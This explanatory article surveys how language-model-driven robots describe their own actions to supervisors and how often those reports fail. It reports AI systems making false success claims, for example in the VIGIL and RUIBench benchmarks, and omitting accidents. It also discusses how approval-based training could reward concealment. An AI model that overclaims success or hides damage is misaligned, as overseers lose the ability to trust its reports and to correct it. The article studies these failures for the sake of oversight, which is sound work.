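# Robots' reports of their own actions as a basis for human supervision

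## What do robots report about themselves, and why would a supervisor rely on it?

A growing number of robots run on language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. Such a robot takes an instruction in ordinary words, plans a series of steps, acts, and can then describe what it did. A *self-report* is any account in words that a robot system gives of its own run on a task. An *episode* is one run, from the instruction to the moment the robot stops. The *supervisor* is the person who approves or rejects the episode, or an automated judge standing in for that person. Often the supervisor has watched little or none of the episode, and so relies mainly on the self-report when deciding whether to approve it.

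### Kinds of self-report

Running narration describes the robot's actions while it works. In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) built a narration system called RONAR for a one-armed home robot. A typical sentence is "The robot is currently in the process of opening the microwave." A final summary covers the whole episode afterwards. In *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023) trained a model to produce such summaries from a simulated robot's video frames; one example is "throw out a chilled piece of apple". A success claim states only that a task or step is done. In a simulation by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *HODAgent*, for example, a humanoid service robot announced, "Arrived at the multi-person sofa."

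A failure explanation gives the reason something was not done, for instance "I could not reach the sink because a chair blocked my arm." Finally, the supervisor can ask questions. In the 2023 work by DeChant and colleagues, one question is what the robot did just before it went to the garbage can, and the expected answer is "cool the apple". *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) describes a farm robot that a farmer can ask, "What is your next action and why?" The language model GPT-4o writes the reply from the robot's plan, so the farmer learns what the robot is supposed to do, which may differ from what it is doing.

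Shorter reports leave out more of what the robot did. DeChant and colleagues pair the apple summary with a longer narration of the same episode, which includes the step "put the knife in the fridge" and no later step that takes it out. The one-line summary is correct but omits the knife, so the next person to reach into the fridge would not know from it that the knife was there. The model learned to imitate short summaries written by human annotators, and the human-written summary used as the correct answer had already left out the knife.

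### The models that plan, move and write

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and returns text. For example, given a photograph of a kitchen table and asked which dishes remain, it answers in a sentence. In a robot, the VLM typically does the planning and the talking. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a current example, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which processes the user's instructions, communicates with people, plans the steps and tracks progress until the task is done.

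A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. According to *ActionCache* (2026), most VLAs consist of a vision-language model with an added "action head". Some action heads produce movement as a sequence of discrete tokens, the way a language model produces words. Others start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short stretch of continuous motion. Both kinds output motor commands rather than descriptions.

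Many systems use both models together. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a VLM that hands physical execution to whichever VLA the developer has connected to it. The VLM then reports on arm movements made by another model, and what it can report depends on which images, sounds and joint readings it receives.

### Approval as a training signal

*Approval* is the supervisor's favourable judgement of an episode. It closes the job, and developers can also use it to train the robot's model. They commonly start by training a VLA to imitate human demonstrations, and can then tune it with feedback. The robot attempts a task, a supervisor rates the attempt or picks the better of two, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make behaviour like the approved attempt more likely. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025)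 lists learning from human preferences among the existing methods for VLAs.

The algorithm learns from the supervisor's judgement, not from the facts behind it. If a reassuring report won the approval, training strengthens whatever produced the report along with whatever did the work. This matters mainly under *partial observation*, when the supervisor sees only part of what happened. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks*, describes a version of this worry, in which an agent whose reward depends on performance that it reports from memory might get more reward by altering the memory than by acting better. He presents this as a possibility to guard against, not as something observed in a robot.

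### Why not simply watch the robot, or read its log?

DeChant and Bauer (2022), in *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language*, made the basic case for robot summaries. They imagine a robot that moves many loads of construction material from place to place. Overseeing this work in real time is impractical, so somebody has to find out afterwards what the robot did. They favor a summary, ideally in natural language because people understand that quickly, and they see two problems with using a complete log instead. A robot that runs on a neural network may have no meaningful log of actions, because the network outputs wheel rotations and joint movements rather than descriptions such as "picked up the plate". Where a complete and readable log does exist, it is far too long for anyone to make sense of in reasonable time.

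DeChant later extended the argument to robots that work far from their operators. He writes that people will have to rely on these robots "to remember, recall, and share information about their actions."

Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A supervisor could watch one of those from start to finish, but not fifty at a time, and manufacturers hope to sell robots by the thousand. The Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) reports 10,000 preorders for the humanoid Neo, made by 1X Technologies, and a goal of 12,000 robots a year at Figure AI. The article expresses some scepticism about the industry's plans, which may well be delayed. It also describes remote operators who step in when a robot gets stuck, but that arrangement would not lead anyone to check a robot that had broken something and carried on.

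The data that Wang and colleagues collected show why a person might find a robot's logs unreadable. Their recordings average about 1,000 moments each, and every moment includes camera images and readings from the joints and the base. At one moment, the entry for the joint that lifts the arm gives a velocity of -0.000206 metres per second and an effort of 40.91% of maximum torque. RONAR translates this as "My arm is raised to about halfway up and holding steady."

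In one study, twenty-four participants looked for the time and cause of four recorded robot failures. They were no more accurate with line plots of every joint and base reading, synchronised with the video, than with the video alone. An interface with written narration made them more accurate and faster. The study was small and covered a single robot, and the participants knew that each recording contained a failure, which a real supervisor would not know. Still, it suggests that a supervisor who ignored the report and went straight to the data would need some help reading it.

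Supervisors need a short account of what a robot did, but that account may not be accurate. In the same work, DeChant and Bauer inspected 50 generated summaries for each type of input. They found no errors in 98% of the summaries the model generated from the planning program's record of the episode, compared with 38% of those it generated from video frames alone. The planner's record lists the robot's planned actions, which match what happened only when every action goes as planned. That holds in their simulated household, but they point out that nobody can assume it in the real world. They also warn that users who come to expect accurate summaries may be unprepared for errors, or for deceit by someone who has hacked into the robot.

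Their method of counting errors could miss omitted events, which matters even more here. They checked the summaries by hand for a wrong action, a wrong object, a wrong place or an invented detail. A summary that left out an accident would have passed all four checks. Their automatic scores compared the generated text with a human-written summary, but that catches a missing event only if the human annotator mentioned it.

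Current systems show a similar slant. Chen and colleagues instruct their model to treat a completed subtask as an attempt, not as proof of success, and to trust the latest camera image over older evidence. Its final summary must state the outcome first, in one to five short sentences, without unsupported detail. Their evaluation uses a separate verifier so that the robot does not judge its own success. These rules are sensible, but Chen and colleagues do not ask for either the summary or the spoken completion message to mention breakages, spills or anything else that went wrong along the way. DeChant suggests training systems to write safety-specific summaries, which would report only actions that were dangerous or otherwise raise concern. That would help if the system can recognise such actions.

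### The broken glass

A kitchen robot is told to clear a table. It carries the plates and cups to the dishwasher and loads them. On one trip, its elbow catches a glass on the counter, and the glass falls behind the counter and breaks. No camera covers that spot, but the microphone picks up the crash, and the torque sensors, which measure the twisting force at each joint, register a jolt in the arm. When the robot finishes, its final summary is, "The table is cleared and the dishes are in the dishwasher."

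This summary is entirely true. The glass was never on the table, so it isn't one of the dishes the summary covers. A supervisor who has only the summary will approve the episode, and the shards will stay behind the counter until someone reaches back there.

The broken glass is missing only from the self-report. It is part of the *world state*, the actual condition of the robot's surroundings, which people can know exactly only in a simulation. It also left traces in the *sensor record*, the raw data stored from the episode: images, depth, sound, joint positions, torques and commands.

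The glass example is invented, but Wang and colleagues recorded a real collision that followed a similar pattern. Their robot's extended arm hit a chair that the camera image did not show. Most participants in their study concluded that the robot had failed to locate the sink. The joint data were more informative than the image, and the narration that used them mentioned the extended arm and warned of an obstruction.

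Two things can be wrong with the content of a report. A *false statement* contradicts the world state. If a plate had still been on the table, "The table is cleared" would have been false, and more specifically a *false success claim*, a report that the task is done when it is not. An *omission* leaves out a relevant event, though every sentence in the report may be true. The summary leaves out both the glass and how often the robot turned left, but only the glass is relevant, because knowing about it could have changed the supervisor's decision.

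True sentences can also mislead less obviously. In one simulated episode from Chen and colleagues, the user told the robot to stop at once and wait. A comparison system, built on a simpler agent design called ReAct, kept walking until it reached its destination and only then confirmed that it had stopped, which was true by then. The automated judge had the full record and marked the episode as a failure, but someone who had received only the confirmation would have had no reason to object.

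Faults in reports differ in cause as well as content. An *honest misjudgement* occurs when the model that writes the report never received the relevant information or misread it. For example, it may have received no sound data, or mistaken the crash for the ordinary clatter of dishes. Such errors are unsurprising. Hansen and Xu call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics, and Google reports that its model assigns a video frame to the correct one of five progress levels 57.4% of the time.

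*Deliberate concealment* requires that the system had the information and left it out because of how it would affect the supervisor. "Deliberate" here means that the report would have mentioned the glass if breakages made no difference to approval. It need not imply a conscious mind. DeChant points out that a crude deception, such as always denying that anything went wrong, needs no memory of events, whereas a sustained deception requires the agent to keep track of both what it did and what it has already told people. A fixed policy of denial is hard to classify, because training could produce a robot that never mentions breakages without ever weighing whether to mention a particular one.

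Content and cause combine freely:

| | Honest misjudgement | Deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Nothing broke," because the model took the crash for clattering dishes | "Nothing broke," although the system had identified the breakage, because the truth would cost approval |
| Omission | No mention of the glass, because no sound or torque data reached the model | No mention of the glass, although the system had identified the breakage, because a mention would cost approval |

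Within each row, the supervisor reads exactly the same words. To tell a misjudgement from concealment, the supervisor therefore needs evidence from outside the report about what information the system had and how it used it.

Whether a supervisor finds the fault depends on whether they start from the report or the sensor record. In a *claim check*, the supervisor takes a sentence from the report and looks for evidence of it in the sensor record. In the kitchen, the camera images show an empty table and a loaded dishwasher, so both claims pass. The supervisor could verify every claim this way without learning about the glass. In an *omission check*, the supervisor takes an event from the sensor record, here the crash and the jolt in the arm, and looks for a sentence that reports it. The robot's report has no such sentence, so this check reveals the omission.

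## How is a report made from cameras, sound and joint readings?

A robot's sensors produce images, distances, audio and joint angles, but the language model that writes the report works mainly with text. Other software therefore has to turn the sensor data into sentences first. If that software leaves out an event, the event cannot appear in the report, however capable the language model is.

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) presents a design for turning camera, sound and joint data into a report. Later researchers have reused the design, compared their own systems with it, or taken test cases from the paper. REFLECT runs after an episode has ended and selects what to keep in order to explain why a robot failed at a task. A person can then use the explanation to debug the robot without reading its logs, or a planning program can use it to correct the mistake.

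### From images and sound to text

The robot's camera records colour images with depth, so each pixel includes a distance. An object detector labels the pixels that belong to each object, such as the pot or the sink, and the depth values place those pixels as labelled points in three-dimensional space. Geometric rules then determine eight spatial relations, such as "inside", "on top of" and "near". For example, a potato counts as inside a bowl if more than half of the potato's points lie within the smallest convex shape that encloses the bowl.

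Some objects can also change state. For a microwave, REFLECT crops the image around it and uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, to choose the best match from a fixed list such as "open" and "closed". REFLECT then builds a *scene graph*, a network in which each node is an object with its state and each link is a spatial relation. The robot is also a node, so the graph can show what the gripper is holding. To keep the graph small, Liu and colleagues include only objects that the robot's plan mentions and objects that have a spatial relation to one of those.

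Sound goes through a similar matching step. The software discards everything quieter than a set volume and cuts the rest into clips. A model trained on paired sound and text converts each clip and each candidate label, such as "water runs in sink" or "something drops", into a list of numbers. REFLECT then picks the label whose numbers are most similar to the clip's. As Liu and colleagues describe the procedure, REFLECT always picks the closest label, so it would mislabel any sound that isn't on the list.

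REFLECT arranges this material in three levels:

- The *sensory-input summary* holds a scene graph for every frame, plus the sound labels.
- The *event-based summary* keeps only key frames. A frame qualifies if the scene graph has changed since the frame before, if a sound starts or ends, or if the robot has just finished a subgoal, which is one step of its plan. REFLECT writes each key frame out as a caption with the time, the current action, the visible objects and any sound.
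- The *subgoal-based summary* keeps only the observation at the end of each subgoal.

### The questions put to the language model

REFLECT then goes through the plan one subgoal at a time. It gives the language model the subgoal and the observation from the end of that subgoal, and prompts it to output only "yes" or "no" for whether the robot achieved the subgoal. If the output is "no", REFLECT retrieves the event-based summary up to that moment and prompts the model to explain what happened and what caused the failure.

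In one simulated episode, the robot has to boil water. It fills a pot at the sink, drops it at 00:36 on the way to the stove, and at 00:44 tries to put it on the burner. The model judges that the robot achieved the earlier subgoals but not "Put pot on fourth stove burner", because the gripper is empty and there is no pot on the burner. The model receives the earlier captions only after this failure. The caption from 00:36 includes the sound label "something drops", and the model correctly explains that the robot dropped a pot filled with water then.

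If the answer is yes for every subgoal but the task still failed, the plan is probably at fault. REFLECT then sends the language model the plan, the definition of success and the final scene graph, with a prompt to explain what was wrong with the plan. In another run of the same task, the robot had put the pot on the fourth burner and turned on the second. A planning program can use the explanation of that error to write a correction, which here is to turn off the second burner and turn on the fourth.

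The explanation of the dropped pot is right about why the water never boiled. In a real kitchen, dropping a full pot would also wet the floor, but neither the captions nor the explanation mentions this. REFLECT includes no question about the floor, since a wet floor doesn't stop water from boiling.

### Results on RoboFail

Liu and colleagues built a dataset called RoboFail to test the system. It contains 100 failures that they injected by hand in AI2THOR, a household simulator, with ten for each of ten tasks. Another 30 failures come from a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, where a person steered the arm to imitate a robot following a plan. Human raters judged whether each generated explanation was correct by comparing it with the one in the dataset. A separate score measures whether the system named the right time for the failure.

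| Setting | Type of failure | Correct explanation | Correct time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A step went wrong | 88.4% | 96.0% |
| Simulation | The plan was wrong | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Real arm | A step went wrong | 68.8% | 93.8% |
| Real arm | The plan was wrong | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Real arm, no sound | A step went wrong | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| Real arm, no sound | The plan was wrong | 78.6% | 78.6% |

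REFLECT received perfect object and state labels from the simulator, so its simulation scores measure how well the summaries and questions work when perception makes no mistakes. With a real camera and microphone, its score for explaining failed steps dropped by about 20 percentage points, which Liu and colleagues attribute to perception errors. The system still nearly always identified when the failure happened.

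Removing the sound lowered both scores for failed steps and changed neither for faulty plans. This makes sense because a microphone can pick up a falling object that the camera misses, whereas turning on the wrong burner is visible in the final state. The samples are small, though. The real-arm percentages fit 16 failed steps and 14 faulty plans, so removing the sound led to three fewer correct explanations and four fewer correct failure times.

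A language model can leave out the most important fact in an episode even when that fact is in the text it is summarising. In another comparison, Liu and colleagues gave the model all the sensory text and asked for a summary, instead of using their structured levels. Correct explanations of failed steps on the real arm fell from 68.8% to 37.5%. In one example, the robot could not pick up an egg because the fridge was closed, but the summary mentioned the empty gripper and not the closed fridge.

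In every RoboFail episode, the robot fails its task. Liu and colleagues did not run REFLECT on episodes in which the robot completed its task but damaged something, so their scores don't measure how well it would do on such episodes.

### The broken glass inside REFLECT

Their description is detailed enough to work out what would probably happen to the kitchen robot that broke a glass while clearing the table.

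The robot's plan mentions plates, cups, the table and the dishwasher, but not the glass on the counter, so REFLECT leaves the glass out of the scene graph unless it stands close to an object in the plan. Suppose the glass is included because it stands just above the dishwasher. If it then falls behind the counter, out of the camera's view, REFLECT deletes it from its accumulated map only if the robot was interacting with it, and a knock from a passing elbow would probably not count. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the rest of the room doesn't change. The final scene graph could therefore show the glass still standing on the counter.

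Even a clear view of the shards might not help, because the list of possible states for objects in the real kitchen does not include "broken". A real mug can be listed only as "filled with coffee" or "empty". The list used in simulation does include "broken" for plates, mugs and bowls.

The jolt in the arm is also missing from the captions, because they have lines for what the robot saw and heard but none for force. The crash, however, is loud enough to pass the volume threshold and probably gets the label "something drops". Its start and end each create a key frame, so the event-based summary contains a written trace of the accident.

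REFLECT then checks whether the plate and the cup are in the dishwasher, and both answers are yes. It retrieves the event-based summary only after a no, and looks for a faulty plan only when the task has failed. Because this task succeeded, the caption that records the crash is stored but never sent to the language model.

If the robot had dropped a plate it was carrying, the same label would have reached the explanation, because the missing plate would have failed a subgoal. The system reports a crash only when it interferes with the task. No part of the system takes into account how a supervisor might react to bad news, so the omission is not intentional. It happens because the system is designed to explain task failures, and the task in this episode did not fail.

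It would probably help if, after a success, REFLECT also sent the event-based summary to the language model and asked whether it contains anything the plan does not account for. The answer might only be "something dropped at 02:10", but that would be enough to make someone look behind the counter. Liu and colleagues had no reason to include this question, given what they were building.

### When the text contradicts the robot's own record

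The language model can also misinterpret the information it receives. Pramanick and Rossi (2024), in *Multimodal Coherent Explanation Generation of Robot Failures*, used REFLECT's method to generate explanations for RoboFail episodes, with the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo writing the text. In one episode, the robot failed to turn on a television. The generated explanation was that the robot could not locate the remote control, but the robot's scene graph showed that it had located the remote on the table, under a book. The human expert explained that the book was blocking the remote.

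The robot's stored beliefs were correct, but its report misstated them, so a self-report doesn't necessarily match what the robot has recorded. A supervisor who read only the report might wrongly blame the camera and replace it with a better one.

Pramanick and Rossi labelled 260 pairs of explanations and records by hand as supported, unsupported or contradictory. They found 29 contradictions, about 11% of the pairs. The set includes explanations written by human experts and excludes cases in which the language model failed to identify when the failure occurred, so this figure is not the model's error rate.

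They then trained a small language model to detect contradictions. The model had already been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they trained it further on robot examples, most of which they generated by altering plans and observations. It scored 0.87 for contradictions on the full test set, where 1 would mean no missed contradictions and no false alarms. The score fell to 0.52 on kinds of task that were absent from its training. Such a detector would be of limited use to the owner of a household robot, which is constantly given new tasks.

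Their definition of a supported explanation is also quite lenient. At least one statement in the record has to support at least one statement in the text, and nothing may conflict. This claim check doesn't require the text to mention everything important in the record, so a report that left out the broken glass would pass. When the system finds a contradiction, it replaces the faulty explanation with a template stating that the robot failed the task because it could not perform a certain action at a certain time. This removes the false statement about the remote control, but the explanation still doesn't mention the book.

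### Narration while the robot works

RONAR, the narration system that Wang and colleagues built for a one-armed home robot, can describe an episode as it unfolds, whereas REFLECT writes its explanation afterwards. RONAR uses camera data, readings from the joints and base, and the robot's current place in its plan. A language model summarises the data in words, and a further step turns those summaries into narration. The user can choose between alerts only, a plain account without numbers, and a full technical account for debugging.

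The narration depends on which moments the software selects. At short, fixed intervals, RONAR measures how much the camera image and the joint positions have changed. It adds up the changes that exceed the average for that task, and when the total reaches a threshold, it marks a *key event* and resets the total to zero. A new step in the plan also counts as a key event.

With the threshold that Wang and colleagues used, this cut the roughly 1,000 moments in an average recording to 30 key events. Of the known failures, 62% had a key event within 1.5 seconds. Using only changes in the plan gave about 12 key events per recording and captured 57% of the failures. A much lower threshold still captured only 74%, with about 251 key events per recording. A failure between two key events can still show up later through its consequences, for instance when the cup turns out not to be in the gripper,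 but an accident with no consequences for the task can't be detected this way.

The selection rule can also miss a robot that stands still because something is blocking it. The rule responds to above-average movement, so a stationary robot adds little or nothing to the total.

RONAR would handle the broken glass differently because it filters objects by distance from the robot instead of relevance to the task. A glass within reach might well appear in the description of the room. However, the robot has no microphone, so it would not record the sound of the crash. The joint readings include motor effort, but the selection rule counts only how far the parts move, so a brief jolt would not trigger a narration by itself.

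Wang and colleagues compared RONAR with REFLECT and several simpler methods on 70 recordings of household tasks. RONAR explained failures about 11% better than REFLECT, but REFLECT had to run without sound, and the results on RoboFail suggest that it does noticeably worse that way. RONAR located failures 50% better with joint and plan data than with vision alone. Summarising each kind of data separately also produced better explanations than giving the language model all the raw data at once.

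In one part of RONAR's two-part user study, people rated narrations from five methods on a scale from 1 to 5 for naturalness, informativeness, coherence and overall quality. RONAR scored 4.50 overall, against 4.13 for a language model that received the raw data directly and 2.81 for REFLECT. Participants did not rate accuracy, so a fluent narration that left out a collision could have scored well.

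In the other part, the search for recorded failures, Wang and colleagues rotated the recordings among the interfaces so that no interface benefited from easier recordings. They report that narration improved both accuracy and speed, but they also describe its accuracy as similar to that of plain video, so the gain in speed is the safer finding.

RONAR can also condense its narrations into a summary of the whole episode, and many of those summaries into an overview of the robot's performance. One published episode summary includes the fact that the robot first failed to put a cup in the sink and needed help from a user. But each layer is based only on the one below it, so an accident missing from the narration cannot appear in the overview, which is what a busy manager is most likely to read.

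### Reports from the plan and reports from video

DeChant and Bauer found that summaries made from a planning program's record contain far fewer errors than summaries made from video. The planner's record is already a list of actions in a structured language, so a small language model called T5 only has to rephrase it. With video, one network has to extract visual features from the frames and another has to turn those features into words.

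They also combined the two by having a model convert the video into an imitation of the planner's record, which T5 then rewrote as a summary. This raised the share of error-free summaries from 38% for video alone to 54%. An intermediate text also helps in REFLECT. Most of the gap remained, however, which suggests that identifying what happened is harder than describing it. The planner's record avoids that difficulty only because it lists intended actions.

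Asking for more detail doesn't solve the problem. When DeChant and Bauer had T5 expand the planner's short record into step-by-step descriptions, it invented details. Most were plausible for a typical household, but many were wrong.

DeChant and Bauer also noticed that serious errors usually involved a word that should not have been there, while missing words tended to be unimportant details, so they suggested scores that emphasise precision. That is a fair reading of their data, in which the robot carried out ordinary chores. But for a robot that sometimes breaks things, the same scores would give little weight to a report's failure to mention the damage.

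The 2023 model by DeChant and colleagues uses video frames to summarise what a robot did and to answer questions. They trained it on questions about which objects were present, what the robot did, and in what order. In simulated rooms used in training, 85.0% of its longer summaries matched the correct account exactly, compared with 47.5% in unfamiliar rooms. Its short answers to questions such as "was there a fork?" were more accurate, at 95.4% in familiar rooms and 90.7% in unfamiliar ones.

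To test how much the model relied on the images, DeChant and colleagues trained another version that received the same set of pictures for every episode. This version could hardly produce a correct long summary. But in unfamiliar rooms, it was right 61.3% of the time when asked what the robot had done just before a given action, compared with 81.8% for the model with the real images. Household tasks follow routines, and a model can learn that a robot usually picks up a knife before it slices an apple. Correct guesses based on these routines make ordinary reports look more trustworthy than they are. A broken glass isn't part of any routine, so the model could report it only by detecting it.

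A supervisor's follow-up questions may not reveal mistakes in a report, because the same model answers them and may well repeat the mistakes. In one episode, it mistook a book for a pen in its short summary, its long summary and its answer to a question. For one type of question about what happened next, 72.5% of the objects missing from the answers were also missing from the long summary, so consistent answers are weak evidence that a report is complete.

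DeChant and colleagues also asked the model about things that never came up in its training, such as "did you water the plants?" The correct answer was always no, and the model gave it 83% of the time in familiar rooms and 86% in new ones. They consider this tendency desirable, because a model should answer yes only when it has evidence. The tendency gives the right answer when nobody watered the plants, but if breakages were also absent from the training data, it would produce a "no" to "did you break a glass?" even if the robot had broken one.

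### What later systems changed

Newer work has mostly replaced REFLECT's hand-built stages with a single model that learns from video. *RoboFAC* (2025) introduced a dataset of 78,000 question-and-answer pairs about robot videos, covering eight types of question, and a compact model trained on it to describe tasks, diagnose failures and suggest corrections. Producing failures on this scale requires automation, and *FailSafe* (2025) reports that RoboFAC and an earlier system, AHA, generated them by systematically disturbing the robot's key positions in a simulator.

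A trained model does not need a list of permitted object states, which removes one reason for missing a broken mug. But its training examples are still task failures, and a model that uses only video cannot detect a crash that happens off camera.

*ThinkAct* (2025), which describes a system that reasons about a scene before the robot moves, converts RoboFail's written explanations into 300 multiple-choice questions. These are easier to score than free text, but the correct answer is always among the options, so a good result does not show that the model would have mentioned the problem unprompted.

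Other researchers train a single model both to act and to describe its actions. *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction* (2025) applies this to a simulated robot that navigates by sight and sound, and reports no loss in navigation performance. The robot learns its descriptions from a separate pre-trained model, such as a VLM, so people don't have to write examples. But this teaches the robot to say what the other model would say about the scene, which may differ from the robot's own reasons for moving.

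The closest successor to DeChant's work is *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024), which stores a robot's experience as a tree. The lowest branches hold raw camera and joint data, and the higher ones describe events in words. Unlike the earlier work, it produces the report when a user asks a question. A language model searches the tree and opens only the branches that seem relevant, which keeps computation low even for months of experience. *Learning to Forget* (2026) addresses what to discard when storing that much experience.

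This handles the broken glass better than a fixed set of questions about subgoals does. If someone asks whether anything fell today, the model could follow the tree down to the right moment, provided that the system stored the sound and a description higher in the tree indicates that the moment is relevant. The answer will be the same as before if the person asks only whether the table is clear.

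Developers of these tools are fairly modest about them. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) came out of an internship at Amazon Robotics and uses simulated and warehouse data. It warns against relying too heavily on imperfect models where safety is at stake, and recommends using the method to complement, not replace, rigorous monitoring and human oversight.

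## How often do robots claim a success they have not achieved?

A success claim is the easiest part of a self-report to check. In a simulator, software can read the world state to determine, for example, whether a microwave is open, and compare that with the robot's claim. Several research groups did this in 2026. Some of the robot systems they tested claimed success in fewer than one in six failed episodes, while others did so in more than four in five. Differences in both the models and the test setups contributed to this spread.

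### A compulsory final report

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark built around the robot's final report. A simulated household robot receives an instruction and, at each step, one colour image from its own viewpoint. It can move, look up or down, act on an object by choosing a pixel in the image, or file a report. It has no map or distance data, and it isn't told whether its actions worked. The robot can end the episode itself only by filing a report. Otherwise the episode stops when the robot runs out of steps (between 5 and 40, depending on the task) or makes too many invalid moves.

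The report consists of a status word and a short written justification. For most tasks the correct word is "success" or "fail". In one group of tasks, the robot instead reports whether an object is on or off, or open or closed. A program scores only the status word, by comparing it with the hidden world state.

There are 1,000 episodes, divided equally among eight kinds of task. The simplest is to click on a named object that is already in view. The hardest require the robot to find something and operate it, or to move an obstacle first. Each episode gets two scores:

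- W (world-state completion) is 1 if the goal holds in the simulated world when the episode ends, and 0 if it does not.
- B (benchmark success) is 1 only if W is 1, the robot ended the episode with a report, and the report matches the world state.

Suppose the task is to turn on a lamp. A robot that turns it on and reports success scores 1 on both W and B. If it turns the lamp on and then wanders until its steps run out, W is 1 and B is 0. If the lamp stays off, both scores are 0, whether the robot reports "success" or "fail". The gap between W and B therefore measures successes that the robot failed to report correctly, and it doesn't reflect failures that the robot claimed as successes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 has a gap of only about 4 percentage points but makes more false success claims than any of the other nine models that Chen and colleagues analysed closely.

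They count false reports separately. Here are four of the 20 models in their main comparison, with every figure a percentage of all 1,000 episodes:

| Model | Goal achieved (W) | Achieved and correctly reported (B) | False reports | False success claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% | 65.0% |
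| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | about 10% | 4.9% |

The last two columns differ because one counts every report with the wrong status word, while the other counts only false reports of "success". "Open" for a closed microwave is a false report, and so is "fail" for a task the robot had completed. The difference is largest for GPT-5.4, with 540 false reports, of which 302 used the word "success". Only 125 episodes ask about the state of an object, so more than 100 of the other 238 false reports must come from ordinary tasks. Some of these may also claim success, but with a different word. A robot that was told to open a fridge and reports "open" while the door is shut misleads its supervisor just as much as one that reports "success", but its report would not be counted among the 302.

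The false-report column also includes a few true statements. In one published episode, the robot had to say whether a microwave was open. Claude Sonnet 4 turned away from the microwave in front of it, went forward, and reported "closed". The microwave was closed, but the scoring rules require the object to be observable at the end, so this counted as a false report. That rule is reasonable for a benchmark about judgement, but it makes the false success claims a better guide than the false-report column to how often a supervisor would receive wrong information.

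InternVL3.5-38B, an openly available model, has the opposite fault of reporting too rarely. It made only 49 false success claims, partly because it ended 66.1% of its episodes with no report. It achieved the goal in 399 episodes but ran out of steps without reporting in 201 of them.

The models' instructions warned against this mistake: "do not report success from visual plausibility alone." To test the warning's effect, Chen and colleagues removed it and a similar line for 20 openly available model configurations. No configuration's overall W or B changed by more than 5 percentage points. They did not run this test on GPT-5.4, Gemini or Claude.

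### Success claims without any progress

In VIGIL, most false claims of success came when the robot had made no progress at all, rather than when it had narrowly missed, for example by leaving a cup a few centimetres from where it should be. The scoring program tracks progress at every step on a scale from 0 to 1, using measures such as the distance to the target and the state of the relevant objects. A score of zero means that the robot is no closer to the target than at the start and has changed nothing that matters to the task. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed closely, between 65% and 88% of false success claims came at exactly zero, including 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 72% for GPT-5.4 and 88% for Claude Sonnet 4. With Claude Sonnet 4, the robot reported success after achieving nothing in about 570 of 1,000 episodes. False claims at scores above 0.75 were rare or absent.

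A robot in VIGIL must judge everything from single images, but false claims also occur when the robot has much better information. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had a language model control a simulated robot with one arm and a wheeled base. The model receives a written list of nearby objects and their locations, taken directly from the simulator, so it cannot misread an image. Its tools for grabbing and placing objects return a message with the result and, if the action failed, the condition that was not met. The robot has only two tasks: putting a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard with three shelves, and swapping two objects.

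The model ends an episode by calling a tool named End-Task. It must submit its assessment of the task's status and a summary of its actions, and a separate program then tests the world state. In one run, part of which Shaji and colleagues print, the model reports that it has put everything away, and the test confirms this. But they list hallucinated task success among the system's significant limitations.

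False reports could do lasting damage in this design. The software saves each End-Task report, with the model's own assessment of whether it succeeded, to a searchable memory that the robot consults when it receives a similar task. If that assessment wrongly records a success, the robot could later retrieve a failed plan as an example of what works, and the supervisor would find the same error in the robot's history.

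### Newer models on harder manual work

The models in VIGIL are no longer the strongest available. Two other groups tested newer models on tasks that need more precise handling. Both used coding agents, programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that let a language model call tools and run code repeatedly until the model ends the run.

In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set 30 tasks for robot arms. The tasks include solving the Tower of Hanoi, building a house of blocks from a picture, finding an egg under one of three pots, responding to calls in a game of Simon Says, and pushing a graphics card into its slot. They were mainly interested in the interface between model and robot, so they ran every task through 13 interfaces. Some require the model to set joint angles, while others let it request a whole operation, such as picking up an object. Some of these also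 let it combine many actions in a short program. Claude Code's success rate ranged from 45% with the worst interface to 81% with the best.

An episode ends when the agent declares the task complete, gives up, or runs out of turns or time. Reaching the goal does not end the episode, so the agent has to decide when it is done. A program scores the episode from the logs, and the agent never sees the result.

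Bai and colleagues measured completion claims on one simulated layout of each task with all 13 interfaces, or 390 episodes per agent. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed completion in 94.6% of all episodes and 82.1% of failed ones. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, claimed it in 91.8% of all episodes and 70.9% of failed ones. These percentages are consistent with 96 claims in 117 failures for Claude Code and 78 in 110 for Codex, and they imply that both agents claimed completion whenever they succeeded. Neither had VIGIL's problem of finishing a task without noticing, but their claims did little to distinguish successes from failures.

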